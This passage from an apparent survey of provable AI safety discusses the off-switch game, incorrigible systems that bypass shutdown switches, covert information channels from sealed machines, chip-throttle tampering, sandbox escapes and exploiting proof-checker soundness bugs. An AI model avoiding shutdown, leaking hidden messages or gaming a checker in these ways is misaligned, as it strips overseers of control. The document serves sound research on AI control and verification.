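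Christiano's definition and QACI weaken the claim that human values are too complicated to refer to in mathematics. But both specifications contain a model of a brain or a universe, so the first premise of the feasibility claim depends partly on the fourth, that people can model the world. A proof that an action meets such a goal would also have to establish what the imagined person would eventually write, and no one knows how to prove that.

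### Leaving the goal uncertain

A machine could instead treat the human's goal as unknown and learn about it from what the human does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the principle behind this approach, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the wider aim "provably beneficial" AI.

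The central theorem comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with colleagues including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan. It concerns a robot that has thought of an action worth U to a human. The robot wants to maximise U but does not know its value. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative.

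Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −20.

| Robot's choice | Expected value to the human |
|---|---|
| Act at once, E[U] | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to the human, E[max(U, 0)] | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Let U be the value to the human of the robot's action, and let switching off be worth 0. If the robot defers, a rational human picks the better option, so the result is worth max(U, 0). Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot keeps its off switch because it learns something useful from the human's decision.

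The result depends on the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, deferring is worth 6 − 14q in this example, which beats switching off as long as q is below about 43%. A more confident robot accepts far fewer errors. If it is 99% sure that U is +10, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1q, so it will bypass any human who errs more than about 2% of the time. If it is certain that U is +10, it will bypass anyone who might press the switch by mistake.

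A robot is sometimes right to deny a person an off switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child one. But a robot that is wrongly confident will also deny a competent adult an off switch.

Later work made the conditions more precise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, whatever the robot believes and however the human errs, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not always enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with private information will sometimes avoid shutdown even when it assists a perfectly rational human, who may not be able to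 see why a plan is good. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less.

A robot can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe route is worth 1 to the human and a risky route is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky route is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the system calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky route at 2 or 54, both more than the safe route's 1, so it takes the risky route whatever the human tells it about θ.

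In 5% of cases the formula is wrong, θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This gives the arrangement a negative expected value, whatever instructions the human gives. An off switch on the risky route doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to gain by continuing. The theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the system has correct beliefs about what the human values. Carey points out that people want an off switch precisely for cases where the designers have made a mistake.

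Carey then considers a system hard-coded to stop when told. The human can order the safe route, and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one, which raises the expected value to 0.9. The design needs only one small module to be correct, rather than all the system's beliefs about human values, and engineers can specify that module as exactly as the thermostat's switch.

The hard-coded rule works only if the system can't avoid the switch. When Carey adds a route that bypasses it, the faulty system takes that route. One proposed remedy is to give the system as much reward for shutting down as it expected to gain by continuing. The system then has no reason to avoid the switch if the detour would reduce its reward, but it takes the detour for even a trivial gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

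An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the usual conditions for corrigibility in every environment where the agent can be shut down, cause a catastrophe or tamper with its own reward. The paper instead proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has met the safety requirements.

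Such a design replaces the goal of friendliness with a narrower one, that people can always stop the machine. Engineers can specify this goal without settling what people value, but to prove that the machine meets it, they still need a model of every way the machine could avoid being stopped.

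## Proofs about effects in the physical world

A proof covers only a mathematical description, while an AI system does its harm outside the computer. Most safety claims worth proving therefore need a mathematical model of the physical world. For example, a model of every way a machine could avoid being stopped has to cover wiring, power supplies and people as well as code. The fourth premise of the feasibility claim is that people can make such models good enough.

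### Does sealing the machine avoid the problem?

Isolating a machine reduces how much of its surroundings a proof has to model. The model could stop at the machine's casing only if nothing inside ever affected anything outside, but people build an isolated machine for its answers, and every answer they use changes what they do next.

The casing is not a clean boundary either. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* Suppose someone proves from a circuit diagram that a program can't change memory cell 2. The program can still change it with a "rowhammer" attack, in which it rapidly rewrites cells 1 and 3 on either side and the electromagnetic disturbance changes cell 2. The proof is correct about the transistors in the diagram, but real transistors behave differently.

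Engineers could also restrict what a sealed machine can communicate, since a clever machine might hide messages or harmful side effects in its answers. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes requiring a proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The machine can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. For example, if asked for the prime factors of 391 in ascending order, it can say "17, 23" or nothing.

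Most useful requests have many good answers. If 1,024 heating schedules would suit a building equally well, the machine's choice among them carries ten bits of information. Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits where requiring a unique answer is impractical, but nobody knows how many bits are safe. One commenter inferred that people would also have to limit how often they consult the machine, and pointed out that it could leak further information through the time or energy it uses for each answer.

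Even a unique answer can be dangerous. If someone asks for the only compound that fits a description and that compound is a poison, the machine can name it and attach a valid proof. The restriction to unique answers stops the machine from choosing a harmful answer when a harmless one would do, but someone still has to work out what effects the answer will have in the world.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

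*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes making proofs about physical effects central to the design of powerful AI systems. Before a system could act on the world, a verifier would check its outputs or its controller against a safety specification, using a world model that predicts the consequences.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the specification and the verifier by how rigorous each is. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect and models that experts have audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people might want. For verifiers, level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee. At levels 6 and 7, a calculation approaches a correct bound if it runs for long enough, but may be wrong when it stops. At levels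 8 and 9, the bound is certain to hold within the world model. Ammann's example of a quantitative guarantee is at most a 1% chance that part of a machine will exceed 15 °C.

A system can therefore belong to the "guaranteed safe" family even if its guarantees are very weak. A high grade on one component also doesn't make up for a low grade on another. If the world model is unreliable, even a perfect verifier only proves things about the model, and those things may not be true of the real world.

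Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a sample specification of harm. In words, it is:

P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

This specification is stricter than a cap on each person's overall risk. The patient in the earlier example has a 50% chance of dying without an operation and a 5% chance with it. If the two risks are independent, there is a 2.5% chance that the operation kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. That is 250 times the limit, so the specification forbids the operation. It also stops the system from saving some patients and killing others, which the simpler cap allows.

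The world model has to predict what would happen both with the AI and without it, under the same chance conditions. Only one of these happens, so no experiment can check the comparison directly. The limit also covers only a single use of the system, and the total risk grows with repeated use. If 10,000 uses each carried an independent risk of 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one such harm would be about 63%.

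A verifier can check safety one action at a time instead of predicting the whole future at once. One design, the black-box simplex architecture, pairs an untrusted advanced controller with a simple backup that engineers have proved safe. Before each action, the verifier checks that the backup could still recover afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

Suppose the sunny room also has a cooler that can stop the room warming whenever the heater is off. The heater and the sun together warm the room by at most 1.5 °C a minute. If the temperature is below 21.5 °C, the untrusted controller is given full control for the next minute. Otherwise, the backup switches the heater off and the cooler on. The room then stays below 23 °C indefinitely, although each check covers only the next minute.

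This answers the common complaint that guarantees over short periods are useless, but it works only where a safe backup exists and can act in time. No backup can recall a released virus or make people forget a message, so a proof about such actions needs a model of their long-term effects.

### Making harm physically impossible

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want every powerful AI to consist of code that carries its own safety proof, and any powerful hardware to run only such code. They would extend such rules to DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories. Breaking a rule would be "provably physically impossible", and they argue that no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

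Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that anything short of a proof is dangerous. Under Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a capable adversary may find.

This holds for a computer that the axioms describe completely, although the proof may be too long for anyone to find. It does not hold when the axioms leave something out. For example, if the engineer's model sets no limit on how much the sun can heat the room, there is no proof that the room stays cool, even though the real room might face north and never overheat.

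One of their hardware proposals, which they credit to Anthony Aguirre, is a chip that needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running. It might work like this:

1. A regulator approves an AI project and issues it with tokens, each valid for a particular ten-minute period.
2. The project distributes the tokens to its chips.
3. At the start of each period, a small circuit on every chip checks the token's signature and time, and halts the processor if either is wrong.
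4. To shut the project down, the regulator stops issuing tokens. Once the last period with a token ends, every chip stops.

The specification is that the processor never runs in a period for which the chip has no valid token. This is almost as simple as the thermostat's specification, and nobody has to define human values to write it. But the conclusion that the regulator can stop the AI depends on several further assumptions:

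- Nobody can forge a token. Digital signatures rely on certain calculations being hard, which mathematicians believe but have not proved.
- The chip's clock is right, and the chip matches its design.
- Nobody can get round the checking circuit and keep the processor working.
- Nobody tricks or threatens the regulator's staff into issuing more tokens.
- No copy of the AI is running on chips without the circuit.

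Tegmark and Omohundro are aware of most of these problems. They suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electric and magnetic fields, so that a chip can erase its keys when someone tampers with it. They describe an attack in which a saboteur hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. They also expect AI systems to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail. Their list of unsolved problems includes proving that sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

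The throttle could still be very useful, because its designers need to model only a chip and its supply of tokens, not everything an AI might do. But "physically impossible" is too strong. Before anyone knew about rowhammer, a proof from the circuit diagram would have shown that attack to be impossible too.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude more generally, on their book's website, that it is probably impossible "even in principle" to prove that a superintelligence will be good, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. That possibility of error rules out an unconditional proof, but not a proof that holds if a given model of the world is right.

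They also say they are not asking for a proof. They approve of society taking justified risks, and doubt that a literal proof would be worth pursuing even if it were possible. They oppose building superintelligence now because they expect disaster by default. They compare the situation to a car that should stop because it is heading for a cliff, not because its seat belts are faulty.

### Can a model be good enough to rely on?

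Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed public critique of these proposals. It raises five objections, beginning with the gap between mathematical symbols and the world. Dickson's example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the code would not cause the onboard software to fail. The tool did not guarantee that the spacecraft would land safely or that its computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

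Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others, agrees that the guarantees are about a model. She replies that a model can be right without being exact, like the over-approximation in the thermostat's proof. Such a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Commenting on Ammann's reply, he called it "risible" to claim that people can build models both reliably cautious and precise enough to be useful.

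His objection is strongest for unfamiliar surroundings. A cautious model has to account for everything that could matter, including things its designers haven't thought of, like the sunny window. People have decades of experience of what can matter in well-understood engineering, but none with the actions of a superintelligence.

Ammann's second safeguard is a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system is running, and switches to a backup if they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. That goes too far, because the guarantee would still depend on the model, which the monitor tests. A more serious problem is that the monitor may detect an error too late.

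Suppose the sunny room has a weak heater that adds 0.3 °C a minute, while the sun adds 0.5 °C. With the heater on, the room warms by 0.8 °C a minute. The original model allows up to 1 °C a minute, so the monitor detects nothing wrong. The temperature rises from 21.9 °C to 22.7 °C, and the thermostat switches the heater off. A minute later it is 23.2 °C. This is the first reading that contradicts the model, and it is already over the limit.

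Learned models can fail in a similar way. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data didn't include the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier should mark such rarely visited routes as uncertified. This is sensible, but it requires the system to detect where its own model is unreliable. According to Delgrange, current methods for verifying agents as they learn either assume an accurate model of the relevant dangers, require an exact description of how the surroundings behave, or don't work for large problems.

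### Viruses, brains and bounds

Dickson's second objection is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI systems for biochemical design should produce only what is "provably safe for humans". Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would mean simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as simple as that one, simulating them all for a year would take nearly a billion billion times as much computing.

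Ammann answers that showing a virus can't infect people doesn't require predicting the illness. It would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no pair lets the virus in. Each check needs a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Because the test is cautious, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

This requires far less calculation, but it also proves less. A sequence can cause harm without being a virus that infects people. Dickson mentions, for example, that somebody could insert it directly into a person's cells. The test also depends on biologists knowing every relevant surface protein and being able to predict how each pair will interact. Hatfield-Dodds says that much of the RNA in the human body is still unidentified, and that the original proposal would need "a thousand years of progress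 in microbiology". Ammann accepts that her version is too hard for current technology.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro describes a simpler rule. He writes that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which DNA sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a synthesiser would provably make nothing else. Engineers could specify this rule exactly, but the proof would cover only what the synthesiser makes. The board would still have to judge whether the permitted sequences are harmless.

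Dickson gives misinformation as another example. Proving that a chatbot's answer can't mislead anyone would require modeling the minds of its readers, but it isn't clear which minds to model, because no one knows who will read the answer or where they will repost it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Ammann largely agrees on this point. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

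The third objection is that even a perfect model of the body would need detailed data about a particular body to start from. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann's idea of bounds deals with this objection well in some cases. The thermostat's proof relies only on the room starting below 23 °C, not on the position of every air molecule. Bounds are much less useful in chaotic systems, where small differences at the start grow into large ones. A cautious model of next month's weather in London would have to allow for almost any weather London gets in that season. Ammann excludes problems dominated by chaos for this reason.

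### Can AI write the models in time?

Dickson's fourth objection is that AI will help with proofs long before it helps with models and specifications, which are the harder part. He expected a general AI to be about as capable as a human expert, at least at first. Experts had already spent millions of hours on basic physics, biological modelling and brain scanning without getting close to what these proofs require. He therefore thought only superintelligence would provide serious help, and that this help would come too late.

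Ammann expected AI to help people write models much as it already helped them write programs. It could suggest parts of a model, extract data from scientific papers and look for surprising consequences that reveal mistakes. Experts would still read and approve the result.

Events since then have favoured Ammann on the speed of AI progress. She had cited AI scores rising from 26% to 63% in a year on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, and AI systems have since proved major open conjectures. Dickson never doubted that AI would improve at proofs, however, and this progress doesn't show that AI can build a trustworthy model of a human body or a society. An AI can check a mathematical proof by computation alone, but somebody has to observe patients to find out whether a model of a disease is right, and that takes time however quickly the AI thinks.

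If an AI writes a model too large for people to understand, they have to trust that the AI is honest and competent, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Ammann would therefore keep the models readable and use narrow AI assistants to help write them. The models could then be no larger than people can review.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson's last objection is that it is hard to confirm that a physical machine matches the one described in a proof. The owner can check every line of the proof and still not know whether the machine is wired as the proof assumes, or whether a manufacturer has added a back door. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware. Dickson thinks reliable guarantees would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

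Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has altered the system since. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince people that a statement is true without revealing why, could protect company secrets. These methods would make it much harder to pass off one program as another. But the cryptography runs on a chip and can't show that the chip matches its design, so someone still has to trust the factory or inspect the hardware. ARIA, the British agency whose programme Ammann now directs, still treats this as an open problem in its 2026 plan.

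### Which machines does the approach cover?

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the networks inside modern AI systems are far too large to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that Guaranteed Safe AI checks what the system proposes to do, so nobody has to prove anything about the network itself. Hatfield-Dodds thinks AI companies would lose to competitors if they instead restricted themselves to tools that write verified software. The restriction would also be easy to undo, since anyone could repeatedly ask the tool for the best next action and carry it out.

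Omohundro argues that powerful AI needs no goals of its own. It can accept formally specified problems and return solutions with proofs, and protected hardware can block everything else. This works only for problems that people can specify formally, which excludes requests such as "advise me about my marriage".

More important for the feasibility claim, Ammann intends the approach only for AI systems that are dangerous but "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles". A superintelligence would very probably outperform the best physicists, and a world model based on today's physics might omit an effect that it discovers, just as circuit diagrams omitted rowhammer. So Ammann's reply shows how people might safely use some very capable systems in well-understood settings, but it doesn't support the claim that they can model the surroundings of a superintelligence acting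 freely.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. In his 2024 plan, the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, proposed to build a "gatekeeper" around powerful AI. Experts would use AI assistants to write a world model and a safety specification, and people would review every change. Other AI systems would train a controller for a particular task and search for a proof that, in every starting condition the model allowed, the chance of an unsafe outcome stayed below a fixed limit. A small, verified proof checker would let the controller run only if the proof was valid.

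Dalrymple wanted the models to come from AI of roughly human ability, so that people could follow the work. The system the gatekeeper checked could be far more capable. By the end of the programme, he hoped to show a controller that outperformed existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or running a mobile phone network. He looked for fields where scientists already understood the main processes, outcomes were predictable in principle, and existing methods could serve as a baseline.

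Dalrymple's wider, political aim was to persuade scientists around the world that people could still benefit from frontier AI if they used it only inside such safeguards. In his simplified model of the competition between AI developers, agreement became possible if the safeguarded route made the world safe against rogue AI in less than 15 years and meanwhile yielded more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

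In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning part of the programme, which was to adapt frontier models for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the necessary skills would appear without special funding. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants, and when ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop, he quickly agreed that they should.

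By May 2026 Ammann had become programme director. Ammann's second version of the plan, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. The tools should let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, while a small human team directs and reviews their work. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, will therefore focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

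The change shows that the programme's leaders no longer expect a gatekeeper to become the world's standard safeguard in time. It is not evidence that gatekeepers can't work, because ARIA did not build one and find that it failed. In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, because the founding paper was less than a year old. More than a year later, Ammann's plan still lists convincing demonstrations among the things the programme has to produce.

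There has been some progress outside computing. The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme describes a project on pharmaceutical supply chains by the start-up HASH. HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients, and is now working with companies to test AI tools. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, where scientists disagree about causes, Ammann suggests checking models for consistency rather than correctness.

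The new plan also requires some trust in AI, which a proof was meant to avoid. Ammann writes that people should not have to trust AI agents blindly, but that how much the agents can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. As the agents produce more of the proofs, the remaining risk lies mostly in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to review carefully.

Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration under the new direction was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. Dalrymple chose information technology partly because results come faster there than in other industries. A firewall is also easier to model, because its surroundings consist largely of messages in formats that engineers have already defined.

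## Verified software and the reliability of proof checkers

Software is one of the easiest things to model exactly, because every programming language and processor follows written rules. It is therefore a good test of the feasibility claim's fifth premise, that engineers can verify a system of the size needed. For decades they could verify only small programs, at great expense. AI systems now write proofs millions of lines long, which nobody can read in full, so much more depends on the sixth premise, that the proof checker deserves trust.

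### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which decides which programs may use which memory and devices. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group's proof, completed in 2009, covers 7,500 lines of the C.

The main theorem is that, for every input, the C code does only what a more abstract description of the kernel allows. To prove it, the team wrote both in the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant, and showed that every step of the C code matches a permitted step of the description. As with the thermostat, the proof relied on invariants. The seL4 project points out that the theorem also rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

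The verification took about 20 person-years, and the whole project, including design and programming, took about 25. The proof has 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of verified C. At the same rate of 20 person-years for 7,500 lines, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,700 person-years, although part of the original effort went into research and tools that later projects could reuse. CompCert, a C compiler, was another landmark. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it at three person-years and 42,000 lines.

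The first seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. *seL4*, a later version of the original paper, adds the kernel's boot code to that list. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues then proved that the kernel's binary code, which the processor runs, correctly implements its C code, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules, so a program can't reach memory it has no permission to use, whatever the program computes.

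This kind of guarantee would help isolate an AI system. It still depends on the hardware working correctly, so a rowhammer attack could change the protected memory without contradicting the theorem. The team also designed the kernel to be easy to verify, which people verifying existing software can't do.

### How AI reduced the cost

In September 2025 Max Tegmark and colleagues published *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, which tested whether AI models could write a program and its proof from a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for programs in Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the routine reasoning, while in Lean the author has to write out more of it. Such scores go out of date quickly, and the best result on an older set of Dafny problems had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

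These were small tasks. Progress on larger ones came mainly from agents that run the checker, read its error messages and keep trying. In an early example described in Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify part of Move, a language for programs that handle digital money. Sergey produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days and estimated that the job would have taken five or six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and filled in routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies, one of which took two days.

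### Proofs for 123 libraries

By October 2026 the proofs needed much less human work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library many generated inputs and checks for crashes.

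EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that a compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs for 239 test programs in a few weeks, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked them. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years.

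In the notation of the thermostat example, S is the compiled test program and E is a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. In this model, the program runs on a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and loads no outside code.

Published figures for the length of the proofs differ widely. Smith (2026) gives a total of 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, while Keles (2026) writes of a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

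The comparison with seL4 makes the newer project look better than it is, because its theorems are much weaker. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy them, as long as it exited normally. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the tests don't use. Anthropic published specifications for the programs it failed to verify, along with many of the successful proofs, and invited others to check the work.

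Another limit, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that most people don't run these libraries on RISC-V processors (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). They run them on x86 or ARM chips with a more complicated standard library, glibc. The routine glibc uses to compare pieces of text when a program starts has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, while the equivalent routine in the RISC-V project's simpler library has 14 instructions and four jumps.

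The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began work on the harder case in mid-September 2026, using AI models under expert guidance. Six weeks later they published a proof that covers a small x86 program from the moment Linux loads it until it exits. The theorem assumes one model of processor, that Linux doesn't refuse requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins.

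### Signal's encryption code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind verified stronger properties of software that people use every day. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the main implementation of the encryption protocol used by the messaging app Signal. One theorem shows that an attacker who steals a key can't use it to read earlier messages. Another shows that a conversation becomes secure again after an attacker has had temporary access to a device.

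The work had three stages, which *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* describes:

1. Researchers and AI models wrote formal specifications of Signal's security goals, and people reviewed every one.
2. AI agents wrote proofs about the compiled code for ARM processors, and Lean's kernel checked them.
3. The researchers put two old, long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. Each time, the agents proved that the altered version was insecure.

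The project took four weeks. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, relays that the project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. It did not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or leaks through timing and power use, and it assumed that the underlying cryptography is sound.

Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, although *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports only "over three million". Nobody has to read them, because the proof checker's kernel checks them. But people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves, nearly three times the length of the whole seL4 operating system kernel.

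At DeepMind, the compiled program went into the theorem unchanged, which avoids a common weakness of AI-written proofs. If an AI reads a program and writes its own mathematical model of it, the proof applies to that model, which may not match the program. Tolmach and Klaus cite tests in which frontier AI models' descriptions of real systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In one case, Claude had essentially reproduced the textbook version of a protocol instead of describing the program it was given.

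These projects greatly weaken the objection that real software is too large to verify, though Chaudhuri says there is still "a long distance to go" before the method covers all the world's software. They also make it more realistic to verify the ordinary code around an AI system, such as the isolated environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026. They don't show that anyone can verify the AI itself, because most of its abilities come from the numbers in a trained neural network, not from code written to a specification.

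### Fermat's Last Theorem

A proof of friendliness might be far longer than any proof a person could write. Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 shows that length alone is no longer a serious obstacle. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995, and mathematicians expected it to take years to put into a form a computer could check.

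Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and used about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so each could see what to prove next.

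The agents were following a known proof, which is easier than finding a new one. It was also easy to confirm that they had proved the right thing, because a separate program checked that their final statement matched the one already in Mathlib. Nobody has a statement of friendliness to use for such a check.

Reading the finished proof at one line a second would take about 150 days without a break, so in practice people who accept it are trusting Lean.

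### Flaws in the checkers

A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a proof checker accept a false statement. Because anything follows from a contradiction, someone could use that statement to get the checker to accept a proof of any other, including that a dangerous machine is safe. In 2026 people found several soundness bugs with help from AI.

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 helped researchers find seven ways to make Rocq accept a false statement. A similar search found none in Lean's official kernel, but on 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program inside the same process as the kernel, and an attacker who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat. The flaw did not affect comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

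Three days later Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked with Fallenstein on HOL4, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's AI-assisted argument exploited an error in how Lean's kernel handled one complicated way of defining data types, so it did not really disprove the conjecture.

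This flaw was more serious because it worked even through comparator. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day.

Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a very short false proof of Fermat's theorem that Lean marked as correct. While testing a code-review tool based on GPT-5.6, the security firm had found an error in a basic function for cutting up text, which Lean's developers have since corrected.

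The trusted base also includes whatever runs the verified program. *Who watches the watchers* describes a test of a compression library. A proof in Lean shows that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte with this library returns the original. A Claude agent ran the library's code more than 105 million times with unusual inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that the verified code had no memory errors, but that the agent found two bugs the proofs didn't cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

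Soundness bugs don't put most machine-checked theorems in doubt. Exploiting one usually takes a strange and deliberate construction, so an honest author is very unlikely to produce a convincing false proof by accident. The risk is greater with an AI trained to produce proofs that the checker accepts, because the training rewards a false proof as much as a true one if the checker accepts both. The events of 2026 show that AI systems are good at finding such flaws.

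### Several checkers

A natural precaution is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people. This greatly reduces the risk of accepting an invalid proof only if the checkers' errors are independent.

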